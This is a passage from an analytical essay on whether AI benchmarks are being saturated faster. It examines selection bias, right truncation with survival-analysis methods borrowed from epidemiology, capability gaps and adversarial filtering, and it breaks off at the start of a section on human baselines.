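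The selection also leans towards new tests. Of the benchmarks that developers featured in 2025, 71.9% were at most about three years old, and 28.1% had come out that same year. Of the 12 benchmarks on Kiela's updated chart, only MMLU is among the 15 most popular in the study. Developers have good reason to prefer recent tests, since customers can't use a test to compare models if every model scores 95% on it. But a chart built from developers' announcements would include many benchmarks that haven't existed long enough to show a long time to human level.

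Developers had also created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and more than half of these dated from 2025. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers now use benchmarks in announcements more to tell a story of progress than to compare models. Their data are consistent with that conclusion but can't show why a developer left out a particular test. The data also cover only one year, so they can't show whether developers used to choose differently.

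### The case for famous benchmarks

Famous benchmarks may still be the fairest test of what AI could do at the time, because researchers tried hardest to beat them. On an obscure test, a long time to human level may only mean that nobody tried to beat it. For example, the open-source record on ARC-AGI-1 rose to 53.5% in the year when the prize drew more than a thousand teams, so researchers may have neglected the test for some of the five years. A random sample of benchmarks would include many that researchers neglected even more.

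The reply holds up well if the question is how soon AI can beat a test that people care about. It is weaker if the score is supposed to stand for a broader ability, because attention to a test also produces methods that work only on that test. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in a February 2011 email that the Winograd challenge would draw engineers towards "clever tricks" for one narrow kind of sentence. Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the challenge's organisers, reprint the email and conclude that he was right.

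VQA had a similar problem. In June 2021, when scores were approaching the human level, Sheng, Singh and colleagues had people question a leading model about pictures to find questions it got wrong (*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, 2021). A wide range of other leading models also did poorly on these questions. People had chosen the questions for their difficulty, so low scores were to be expected, but the scores do suggest that the standard test overstated the models' ability.

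The trend depends on whether researchers put the same effort into benchmarks in every period. If large companies now start working on new benchmarks within weeks, whereas progress on MNIST depended on a small research community, saturation times would shrink even if both tests required the same improvement in AI. Some of that extra effort improves AI in general, which is real progress, but some only improves results on one particular test, and we can't tell how much of each occurred from the dates on a chart.

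## Why can recent benchmarks look fast when nothing has changed?

A list of times to human level includes recent tests such as GPQA and ARC-AGI-2 only if models have already beaten them. A benchmark released two years before the data end is therefore included only if models beat it in under two years, but one released 20 years before could have taken almost 20 years.

Statisticians call this right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates it with a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. People whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the sample only if they died within about 16 days, and people whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died within about five. The second group will show a shorter average time to death even if the disease progresses no faster in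 them. A list of beaten benchmarks is truncated in the same way, with a benchmark's release corresponding to the first symptoms and its first human-level score to death.

### The size of the effect

Suppose benchmarks have always taken five years on average to beat, and an unbeaten benchmark has the same chance of being beaten next month whatever its age. The times taken to beat benchmarks then follow an exponential distribution, and the share still unbeaten after c years is e^(−c/m), where m is the mean time in years. With a mean of five years, 67% are still unbeaten after two years, and models have beaten the other 33%.

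The average time among the beaten benchmarks follows from a short calculation. Call this average A, and call the unbeaten share q. The unbeaten benchmarks have already lasted c years, and since their age doesn't affect their chances, they will last another m years on average, or c + m in total. The two groups together must average m:

m = (1 − q) × A + q × (c + m)

Solving for A and putting in q = e^(−c/m) gives:

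A = m − c / (e^(c/m) − 1)

| Years from release to cut-off (c) | Share beaten | Average time among those beaten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 4.6 years |
| 10 | 86% | 3.4 years |
| 5 | 63% | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 33% | 0.9 years |
| 1 | 18% | 0.5 years |

The true average time to saturation is five years in every row, but a plot of the last column against release date would make benchmarks appear to saturate almost ten times faster than they used to.

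The averages for recent benchmarks also depend very little on how long such benchmarks really last. With a two-year window (c = 2), a true mean of 2.5 years gives an average of 0.87 years among those beaten, and a true mean of 10 years gives 0.97. Both are close to one year, half the length of the window, because the completed times are spread almost evenly across it. Recent benchmarks could last twice as long as older ones, and a list of completed times would still seem to show them being beaten faster.

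The effect depends on times varying from one benchmark to the next. If every benchmark took exactly five years, the list would have no recent entries, and so no false trend. In reality the times vary a lot, even among benchmarks released in the same year. The variation doesn't have to be exponential, which I assumed for convenience. If half of all benchmarks had a mean time of one year and the other half a mean of nine, the average among those beaten would fall about as steeply, from 3.6 years for 20-year-old benchmarks to 0.7 for two-year-old ones.

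When the number of benchmarks is growing rapidly, an average over all of them is biased further toward short times. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains that when cases are multiplying in an epidemic, a larger share of them are recent, and recent cases enter the data only if their stays were short. It adds that this truncation can remain a problem late in an outbreak if researchers use time as a predictor, because they are then comparing recent cases, which truncation affects strongly, with early ones, which it hardly affects. A plot of time to human level against release date compares recent and early benchmarks in the same way.

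### Incubation times in epidemics

Researchers met the problem in the 1980s, when they were trying to measure how long people carry HIV before they develop AIDS. They studied blood-transfusion patients because doctors could often date the infection. But *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) points out that nobody knew how many people had caught the virus this way. The data covered only those who had already developed AIDS. Someone infected in 1984 would appear in a dataset ending in 1986 only if they became ill within about two years, so a plain average of the recorded times was bound to be too short.

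Estimates of the AIDS incubation period did rise over the following years. *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion* (Medley, Anderson and Cox, 1987) cites a recent statistical analysis that put the mean at 4.5 years, with wide confidence limits, and gives its own figure of 8.23 years for patients infected between the ages of 5 and 59. *A meta-analysis of estimates of the AIDS incubation distribution* (Cooley, Myers and Hamill, 1996) combined 12 studies and found a median of about 10 years. Truncation probably isn't the only reason for the rise, because the studies used different methods and patients of different ages, and a less formal study before 1987 had already suggested 15 years.

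COVID-19 is a cleaner example because researchers analysed the same data with and without a correction for truncation. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* reports that, in data ending on 20 January 2020, the average incubation period was 3.49 days without the correction and 4.69 days with it. Data running to 9 February gave 4.84 days, which is much closer to the corrected early estimate than to the uncorrected one.

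The correction that Lagakos and his co-authors developed for AIDS works backwards from the longest times to the shortest. It can be tried on a made-up list that contains only beaten benchmarks:

| Released | Beaten in first year | Beaten in second year | Beaten in third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years before cut-off | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 years before cut-off | 4 | 3 | not observable |
| 1 year before cut-off | 4 | not observable | not observable |

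By a plain count, models beat 12 of the 20 benchmarks, or 60%, in the benchmarks' first year. The correction starts with the third year, which only the oldest group has reached. Models beat two of that group's nine benchmarks in the third year and the other seven, or 7/9, within two years. The two older groups have both reached the second year. Models beat 14 of their benchmarks within two years, including eight in the first year, which is 4/7. Multiplying 7/9 by 4/7 gives a corrected first-year share of 4/9, or 44%.

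That is 44% of the benchmarks that models beat within three years, not 44% of all benchmarks. The nine in the oldest group might be nine out of ten or nine out of ninety, and we can't tell which from a list of completed times. Seaman and colleagues devote much of their review to this limit. We can get around it by assuming that all the times, including the long ones, follow a particular mathematical curve, but they warn that a curve can fit the observed times perfectly and still be wrong for longer ones.

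For epidemic data, *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* recommends publishing estimates both with and without the adjustment for truncation. Anyone who publishes average saturation times for benchmarks could do the same, so that readers can see how much of a trend depends on the adjustment.

### The old tests that people remember

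Data can also leave out early cases, as the transfusion records do. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* explains that they include only people diagnosed with AIDS between 1982 and 1986. Someone infected in 1978 who became ill within three years would therefore be missing, so the early infections in the data have unusually long incubation times.

Charts tend to leave out short-lived old benchmarks, even without a formal rule excluding them, because the old tests people remember are mostly those that researchers used for a long time.

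In the imaginary world where benchmarks always last five years on average, suppose people remember an old benchmark only if it was still unbeaten after 12 years. About 9% of benchmarks would pass, and they would last 17 years on average, because they would last five more years after the first 12. The time models need to beat a benchmark would then seem to have fallen from 17 years for the remembered old ones to 0.9 years for those released two years ago. The 12-year rule is invented and much too strict, since ImageNet is famous and took only six years. Even so, MNIST's 18 to 20 years would be unremarkable among benchmarks chosen this way.

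Some evidence suggests that the older benchmarks still cited today are a small selection. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a slide showing error rates in American government speech tests from 1988 onwards, includes Switchboard, Resource Management, ATIS and several others. Of these, only Switchboard appears on Kiela's chart.

Other old tests left little room for progress from the start. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tried rules that used a single attribute of each example, such as one measurement of a flower. On most of the datasets he studied, the best such rule was as accurate as the rules produced by most machine-learning systems. Datasets like these were of little use for comparing more elaborate systems. They also generally had no human score, so they can't appear on a chart scaled to human performance.

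None of this shows that models would have reached human level quickly on the forgotten tests. Researchers may have dropped some of the speech tests while machines were still well behind people.

### Keeping unbeaten benchmarks in the count

The researchers studying AIDS cases from transfusions had no register of people who were infected but still healthy. The release dates of unbeaten benchmarks are public, so an analyst can keep censored benchmarks in the data, meaning those that models haven't beaten when the data end. A censored benchmark's time to human level is unknown, but it must be longer than the benchmark's present age.

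The usual way to combine completed and censored times is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, published in 1958. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live after a treatment. For benchmarks, it produces a survival curve, which shows the estimated share still unbeaten at each age. The curve drops only at ages when models beat a benchmark, and the size of each drop depends on how many benchmarks were still unbeaten and under observation just before.

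In an example with six benchmarks, models beat three after 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 years, and the other three are unbeaten at ages 1.2, 2.5 and 3.0 years.

| Age in years | Unbeaten and observed just before | Beaten at this age | Estimated share still unbeaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5/6 × 3/4 = 63% |
| 2.0 | 3 | 1 | 5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 42% |

The count falls by two between the first two rows. One benchmark has been beaten. Another, unbeaten at 1.2 years old, drops out because it hasn't yet reached 1.5 years, so its outcome at that age is unknown. It still counted as a survivor at 1.0 years because it had passed that age unbeaten.

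The median is the age at which the curve first reaches 50% or less, which is 2.0 years. Using only the three beaten benchmarks would give 1.5 years, and treating the unbeaten benchmarks' present ages as final times would give 1.75, both of which are too short. The mean can't be estimated without further assumptions because the curve never reaches zero. With only six benchmarks, the standard error of the 42% is about 22 percentage points.

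The method assumes that when a benchmark drops out of the data, the reason is unrelated to how soon models would have beaten it. This is reasonable if the data end on a certain date, but researchers also abandon benchmarks. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language tests, gives the example of the Story Cloze Test, in which a system picks the right ending for a short story. Systems were still relatively far behind people on it, but by October 2019 nobody had submitted a result to its leaderboard for over a year. Researchers had apparently lost interest after finding that differences in writing style gave away many of the right endings. It would be wrong to count this test as if every model up to 2026 had tried and failed to beat it, and fairer to censor it at the date of the last serious attempt.

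*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also stop reporting tests on which their models do well. If they stop when scores are just short of the human baseline, the benchmarks closest to being beaten leave the data early, and the survival curve makes benchmarks look more durable than they are. But an analyst can't count every dropped benchmark as beaten. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but warns that developers may also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons. The best solution would be for someone else to run the newer models on the old tests.

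As of December 2026, there appears to be no published survival analysis of how long AI benchmarks last. Incomplete records are one obstacle. Many benchmarks in the 2022 count by Ott and colleagues have results from only one or two dates, so it would be hard to tell when researchers last made a serious attempt at them.

Researchers have used survival methods to study the related question of how an AI agent's risk of failing changes during a long task. One 2025 analysis found that a constant risk explained the data well, but later analyses found that the risk declined as the task went on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same decline even if the risk within each task is constant.

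The same objection applies to benchmarks. Models beat the easy ones early, so those still unbeaten after five years are mostly hard, and the chance that models beat a surviving benchmark in the next year will tend to decline as it ages. The Kaplan-Meier estimator can handle this because it doesn't assume a constant chance. But an analyst who saw the decline could easily mistake it for a slowdown in AI progress.

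### Comparing benchmarks at the same age

A simpler check, which needs no survival curve, is to group benchmarks into cohorts by release period and compare the share of each cohort that models beat within 24 months of release. Every benchmark gets the same 24 months, so later ones don't look faster just because they are newer. In the world where benchmarks always last five years on average, the share would be about 33% in every cohort.

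To compare cohorts at 24 months, every benchmark in them must be at least 24 months old when the data end. With data up to December 2026, the newest cohort can include releases up to December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, so it is too recent to include, even though models have already beaten it. Including it while leaving out unbeaten benchmarks of the same age would bring truncation back. A comparison at 12 months could include it now, but would miss any change among benchmarks that take longer than a year to beat.

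The list of benchmarks matters more than the arithmetic. Someone would have to fix a rule for inclusion that doesn't depend on what happened later, such as every language benchmark published at certain conferences with a measured human score. For each one, the list would need:

- the release date
- the human baseline, fixed at release
- the date of the first AI score at or above that baseline, if there is one
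- the date of the last serious attempt

The list of benchmarks would also have to be fairly long. If models beat 10 of 30 benchmarks in an early cohort within 24 months and 16 of 30 in a later one, the share rises from 33% to 53%. Chance could plausibly explain that 20-point rise, because the standard error of the difference is about 12.5 percentage points. With around 50 benchmarks in each cohort, the same rise would be about twice its standard error, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously.

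Studies that look at many benchmarks on a single date don't make this comparison, and their results are easy to misread. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* found 25 benchmarks on which no model from the three developers had reached 80%. Of these, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024, and two from before 2023. The paper takes this as a sign of rapid saturation. The pattern suggests that benchmarks in the sample don't usually last long, but it can't show that their lifespans are getting shorter. If the average lifespan had stayed at two years, models would have beaten 92% of the five-year-old tests and only 39% of the one-year-old ones, so most of the unbeaten tests could easily be new.

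The 2019 survey of language tests also found that systems were generally further behind people on newer tests, but it interpreted this more cautiously, suggesting that it "may just be because they are newer". New benchmarks therefore seem easy to beat if we look only at how long the already beaten ones took, but hard to beat if we compare scores on a single day. Akhtar and colleagues, who also compared benchmarks of different ages at one point in time, recommend that future studies use leaderboard data that follow scores continuously. Comparing benchmarks at the same age would also require such data.

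### What truncation cannot explain

Truncation most distorts lists and averages of completed times. It distorts a chart less if the chart also shows benchmarks that models haven't beaten. The 2023 chart from Contextual AI does this, and its line for BIG-Bench Hard visibly stops below the human level. The 2021 chart by Kiela and colleagues has the same format, but systems had already beaten all six of its benchmarks, so it had no unfinished lines to help readers notice the truncation.

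For the nine charted benchmarks with a usable time, the fitted time fell by 10% per year of release. If benchmarks of the same nine ages had always lasted five years on average, truncation at the end of 2023 would make their expected times appear to fall by about 4% a year. If they had always lasted ten years on average, the apparent fall would be about 6% a year. On these assumptions, truncation could account for around half of the decline at most. The preference for long-lived old tests could account for some of the rest.

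Truncation cannot produce a rise in the share of benchmarks beaten by a fixed age, provided that every benchmark has reached that age. The charted benchmarks show such a rise: systems beat none of the three from before 2010 within two years, but four of the six from 2016 onwards, if SQuAD 1.1's time of about two years counts. These benchmarks are few and famous, so the way people chose them could still explain the rise. If a complete list showed the same thing, systems really would be beating newer benchmarks sooner, though perhaps only because those benchmarks had smaller starting gaps.

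## Are benchmarks built to be just out of reach?

Models may reach human level on newer benchmarks sooner because designers now set the difficulty closer to what models can already do. The time this takes is the initial gap between models and humans divided by the speed of progress, so a smaller gap shortens it just as faster progress does. Telling these two causes apart requires measuring the gap in units of ability, not percentage points.

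### Measuring the gap

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to do this. They place models and benchmarks on one scale and assume that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the score is 50%. The slope α is smaller when the tasks vary more in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, scores rise quickly once models reach that level, but if they range from easy to very hard, scores rise slowly.

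Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with rescaled numbers. According to Epoch AI, the record score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The formula can be turned round to give the capability behind any score. If the human baseline is h and the best score at release is s, the distance between them is:

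starting gap = [ln(h / (1 − h)) − ln(s / (1 − s))] / α

The difficulty D no longer appears. A benchmark of research mathematics can be far harder than one of school arithmetic and still have a smaller starting gap, if the best AI at its release was also far more capable. Ho and colleagues find that benchmark difficulty and model capability have both risen over time, but we can't tell from that alone whether the gaps have grown or shrunk.

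For a benchmark with a human baseline of 90% and a starting score of 10%, the numerator is 4.39. The gap is 28 index points if the slope is 0.157 per index point, and 14 if it is 0.314. The table shows what happens at two speeds of progress.

| Starting gap | Speed per year | Score after 6 months | Score after 1 year | Time to human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 14 points | 25% | 50% | 2 years |
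| 14 points | 14 points | 50% | 90% | 1 year |
| 28 points | 28 points | 50% | 90% | 1 year |

Halving the gap and doubling the speed give the same time to human level and the same score in every month along the way, because the scores depend only on the slope multiplied by the speed. Neither a saturation chart nor even the complete score history would therefore show which change occurred.

Results on other benchmarks would help distinguish faster AI progress from a narrow gap on one test. If AI progress had doubled in speed, the same models' scores would also be rising twice as fast on other benchmarks, whereas a narrow gap would affect only that test. This is why Ho and colleagues warn that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession may be "somewhat misleading" as a sign of acceleration when nobody knows their slopes or relative difficulties.

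The curve is simplified in that it gives each model a single capability, although some models are better at code and others at images, and it ignores lucky guesses and faulty questions. Correcting for these would still not make it possible to separate the gap from the speed with only one benchmark.

### Why makers aim close to the frontier

A test can't rank models that all score zero on it. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable.

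The S-shaped curve implies that a benchmark far too hard for two models barely separates them. Two models 5 index points apart, or about four months of progress at the recent speed, score about 40% and 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.157 and a difficulty midway between them. If the benchmark is instead so hard that the weaker model gets 1%, the stronger one gets about 2%. On 500 questions, the 20-point difference is more than six times its standard error, but the 1-point difference could easily be chance. Someone who wants to compare this year's models therefore has good reason to choose tasks that those models can partly do, or will be able to do soon.

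*The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, an essay that Epoch AI published in 2025, argues that benchmark makers have always picked tasks within reach of the models of their day rather than tasks that would matter most to the economy. It adds that researchers may have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2016, people working on language models hardly expected them to do economically useful work, so they made do with cheap and fairly simple substitutes for it. Both explanations imply small starting gaps, but the essay is about why high scores had changed the economy so little, and it doesn't measure how the gaps changed over time.

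People at Epoch AI still hold this view. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that makers often calibrate benchmarks against past AI capabilities instead of human performance. Greg Burnham gave a slightly different history on Epoch AI's podcast in May 2026. He said it used to be "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero", and that many early benchmarks tested some random niche merely because AI couldn't handle it. He said makers now have to be cleverer to find a task that models can't do, and they sometimes guess wrong. If he is right, models that scored zero on an early benchmark could have been close to solving it or far from it.

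Burnham recommends testing current models early. Before building anything, the benchmark's maker gives a coding agent one sample task and watches how far it gets. The maker can then release a small set of the hardest planned tasks as a trial while preparing the rest. This avoids wasted work, but it ties the design to the models available at the time, and models improve while the benchmark is being built.

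The delay between piloting a benchmark and releasing it can make AI appear to have sped up more than it has. Suppose pilots show a gap of 28 index points between models and humans, and the benchmark takes six months to build. At 14 points a year, models close 7 points of the gap before release and the rest in the next 18 months. At 28 points a year, they close 14 points before release and the rest in the next six months. Progress is only twice as fast, but the time from release to human level has fallen to a third. In general, that time is the gap in the pilots divided by the speed of progress, minus the building time. If the result is negative, models reach human level before the benchmark is released.

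Models could already do many of the tasks in MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test, before its release. Its developer, Adamczewski, said on the podcast that he had meant it to be very hard. He concluded that even a maker who allows for future progress "might still be underestimating it". *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) had announced preliminary results in April 2026 under a title saying that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

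The finished version came out in June with 25 programs to rebuild, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One of them is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251, and the best AI versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 also led the overall ranking at release with 56%, but that every model failed the most complex programs.

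Even so, MirrorCode's design offers some protection against a wrong guess about what frontier models can do. Its programs range from small utilities to projects of roughly 100,000 lines, so scores should rise fairly gradually as models improve. Models can start with a respectable score and still have plenty of room to improve. A benchmark of 25 programs of similar size is riskier, because models may fail them all one year and rebuild them all the next.

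Benchmark makers can also move the starting point after release. Epoch AI's regularly updated MirrorCode leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and counts only the 15 medium and large ones, which lowers a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. Epoch also raised the limit for many attempts from one billion to ten billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which may raise scores. Epoch warns against comparing the leaderboard with the original paper, and a chart that combined the two would show a jump unrelated to AI progress.

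### Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong

Some benchmark makers go further than piloting and use adversarial filtering, which means running a current model on a large pool of questions and keeping only the ones it gets wrong.

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *SWAG*, a test with about 113,000 questions. Each question describes the start of a scene from a video, and the model picks the most likely continuation from four. People had described what happened next in the video, and a language model wrote many false endings. The researchers then trained classifiers to spot the false endings, replaced the ones they caught easily, and repeated the process until the classifiers did little better than chance. Crowd workers checked the results.

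The best system in the SWAG paper, which appeared in August 2018, scored about 59%, against 88% for people. That October, Google researchers presented BERT, a language model that scored 86.3%, just above the 85.0% they gave for a human expert. BERT passed the expert's score only two months after the SWAG paper appeared because SWAG's filter had used much weaker models.

For *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues first examined why BERT had done so well on SWAG. When they trained and tested it on the endings alone, without the preceding scene, its accuracy fell by only about 12 points. It was evidently picking up differences between human and machine writing. They kept the format, used a better language model to write the false endings, and used BERT as the filter. BERT scored about 47% on the new test, and people scored 95.6%.

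Models took about four years to reach human level on HellaSwag, more than 20 times as long as on SWAG, although the two benchmarks came out nine months apart and used the same basic format. AI progress had not slowed anywhere near that much. Much of the difference came from the choice of filter, though the later habit of testing models with few or no training examples probably also delayed human-level scores on HellaSwag.

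Most of HellaSwag's 48-point gap closed within a year. The GPT-3 paper listed the record as 85.6% in the spring of 2020, a rise of 38 points, but the last 10 points took another three years. On the S-shaped curve, after allowing for guessing, those 10 points account for more than a third of the whole gap in ability, which partly explains why they took so long.

Filtering makes the starting score hard to interpret. For example, if a model answers half the questions in a pool of 1,000 correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its true score on the pool is 50%.

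| | Easier half | Harder half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the pool | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on the first run, so kept | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Expected correct answers from an equally able model | 45 | 45 | 90 |

Suppose a model answers 18% of the candidate questions correctly, and the benchmark maker keeps only the 500 or so that it got wrong. The model's score on the benchmark is then 0%. A second model that is equally able, but whose errors are independent of the first model's, should get 90 of the 500 right, or 18%. A chart would show a rise from 0% to 18% even though the second model is no better than the first. The first model's score would rise by the same amount if its answers varied at random and it took the test again.

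Independent errors are an extreme assumption. Models trained on similar data tend to fail on similar questions, so a real second model would probably score less than 18%. Filtering with more models also shrinks the effect. If a question is kept only when two such models both miss it, about 410 questions remain, and a third model would get 11% of them right.

Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, was built from difficult questions submitted by experts. Its creators tested the questions on several leading models and rejected those that the models answered correctly. The models made over 70,000 attempts and failed about 13,000 questions, which went on to human reviewers. The finished exam has 2,500 questions. The leading models still scored a few per cent on it at release. The creators attributed these points largely to randomness in the models' answers, much as in the example above,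 and cautioned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and a strong model gets 90% of the other 980 right. It misses 98 sound questions and is almost certainly marked wrong on all 20 faulty ones, so faulty questions rise from 2% of the pool to 17% of the filtered test. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the official answer to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's creators found a lower share. Filtering is probably not the only cause, since the questions are also very hard to check, but it makes expert review more important.

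### What a first score near zero reveals

A low starting score is not a reliable sign that a benchmark will take long to saturate. In the table of three cases, a score of 10% corresponds to a gap of 28 points in one case and 14 in another. Scores at or near zero are even less informative, because the curve is almost flat there.

If the best model solves none of the 50 problems on a test, the test's maker can't tell whether the model's true success rate is 0.1% or 5%. A zero is almost certain at 0.1%, but it would still turn up about once in 13 tries at 5%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.157, these two rates are 25 index points apart, or nearly two years of progress at the recent speed.

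Ho and colleagues think their scale probably overestimates how difficult the newest benchmarks are, because few models have done well on them and most of the available scores come from the flat part of the curve. If so, the gap between models and a new benchmark looks larger at release than it is, and when models close it sooner than expected, observers may mistake this for a burst of progress.

More attempts would narrow the range. If the model tried each of the 50 problems 100 times, a rate of 0.1% would produce about five correct answers and a rate of 5% about 250. Adding some easier problems would also help, because the score would then start on the steep part of the curve. Both changes cost money, and adding easier problems would also give the benchmark's maker a less impressive headline.

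A near-zero score does at least show that the best models can't yet do most of the tasks under the conditions of the test. Changing those conditions can make a large difference. On BIG-Bench Hard, it closed the gap between model and average person without any new model. To build that benchmark, Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, filtered whole tasks instead of single questions, and kept 23. OpenAI's Codex averaged about 57% when it had to answer directly, below the average person's 67.7%, but about 74% when prompted to write out its reasoning first.

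### Tests that were made to last

Some well-known benchmarks were meant to be far beyond the models of their time. If they really were that hard and models still caught up quickly, AI must have been improving fast.

SuperGLUE is an early case. After systems had caught up with people on GLUE, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) asked other researchers to propose tasks that were beyond current systems but that most educated English speakers could do. They used one recent model, BERT, to choose among the tasks, keeping those on which it was still well behind people. Their best BERT-based system averaged 71.5, against 89.8 for people. Five months later, Google's T5, a successor to BERT, scored 88.9. Closing the remaining 0.9-point gap took more than a year.

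FrontierMath was much more ambitious. Epoch AI commissioned mathematicians to write original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve, and released the benchmark in November 2024. Leading models solved under 2% of the problems. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%, but the version it later released scored about 10% in Epoch's own test.

Epoch then added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 research-level problems. *Scientific American* reported that about 30 mathematicians met in Berkeley in May 2025 to complete it, with a reward of $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. So even here, difficulty was judged partly by what a current model couldn't solve. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a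 revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

AI went from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in 14 months, on problems that few people alive could solve. That is a remarkable sign of what AI can now do, but it doesn't show how fast AI improved, because the two scores fit different speeds equally well. If AI improved by 14 index points a year, it gained about 16 points in that time, and the rise from 5% to 97.6% implies a slope of about 0.4, meaning that the problems were fairly close together in difficulty. If it improved twice as fast, it gained about 33 points and the slope was about 0.2.

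People who argue that progress is accelerating usually cite experts' surprise, but surprise shows only that people overestimated how far models had to go or underestimated how fast they were improving. In 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao saw some of the hardest problems in the original FrontierMath and expected that AI would not solve them for several years at least. Less than two years after FrontierMath's release, models had nearly completed a tier meant to be even harder. If forecasters always assume that scores rise 7 points a year and they always rise 14, models will beat every benchmark in half the expected time without any acceleration.

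Progress can also fall short of what a benchmark's creators considered plausible. "Humanity's Last Exam" described it as plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. On the leaderboard that the University of Sydney (2026) cited in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with 38.3%, which was still a large rise within a year.

How long a benchmark lasts also depends partly on lucky timing. Burnham describes a few sudden jumps in AI progress, roughly at GPT-4, at the first reasoning models, and when coding agents began to work well. A benchmark released just before a jump will saturate quickly, whatever its maker intended. SWAG came out two months before BERT, and FrontierMath six weeks before the announcement of o3. Estimating a benchmark's lifespan by dividing the gap by an average speed of progress works tolerably well over several years, but it can be badly wrong over several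 months.

I think the Tier 4 result suggests fast progress more strongly than the saturation of SWAG or SuperGLUE does, because Epoch put far more effort into making the problems difficult and models had to solve nearly all of them. It would be convincing only if we knew that the gap between models' ability and the benchmark's difficulty at release was at least as large as on earlier benchmarks that lasted longer. Research mathematics is much harder than choosing how a scene ends, but the models of 2025 were also much better than those of 2018.

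Benchmark makers also can't set a human-level target further ahead of AI than the best experts are. Suppose the best experts are at 160 on the index for text questions that they can answer in a few hours, and AI is at 118 and gains 14 points a year. A benchmark that targets those experts' level takes three years to beat if it comes out now, two if it comes out next year, and one if it comes out the year after. AI improves at the same rate throughout, and models beat all three benchmarks in the same month. As AI approaches expert level on a kind of task, the time to human level on new benchmarks of that kind has to shrink towards zero.

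In its May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI called the usual kind of benchmark obsolete, meaning one made of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do within hours. It advised benchmark makers to give up at least one of these features, for example by using pictures. As a quick experiment, its staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models to identify the step in the manual that first used each part. Top models scored around 40% on this task, which seemed to take people well under half an hour. Benchmark makers could also use longer projects or work that needs human graders, though both are more expensive.

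The newsletter's remaining option is to build benchmarks that exceed human ability. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, chosen so that a computer can check any solution. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that the selection favours problems likely to need ideas that people would recognise as new. Such a benchmark has no human score, so time to human level is undefined for it.

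## What counts as human level, and how much does the date move?

On benchmarks with a human score, the same models reach human level sooner or later depending on whose score is used. Suppose the best AI score on a test starts at 50% and rises by 15 points a year. It passes a human baseline of 80% after 2.0 years, one of 90% after 2.7 years, and one of 95% after 3.0 years. Real scores usually rise more slowly near the top. If the score instead follows the S-shaped curve from the previous section and also reaches 80% after two years, it reaches 90% after 3.2 years and 95% after 4.2.

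Published baselines for a single test can easily differ by this much, because researchers have obtained them in very different ways.

### Two annotators and a few transcribers

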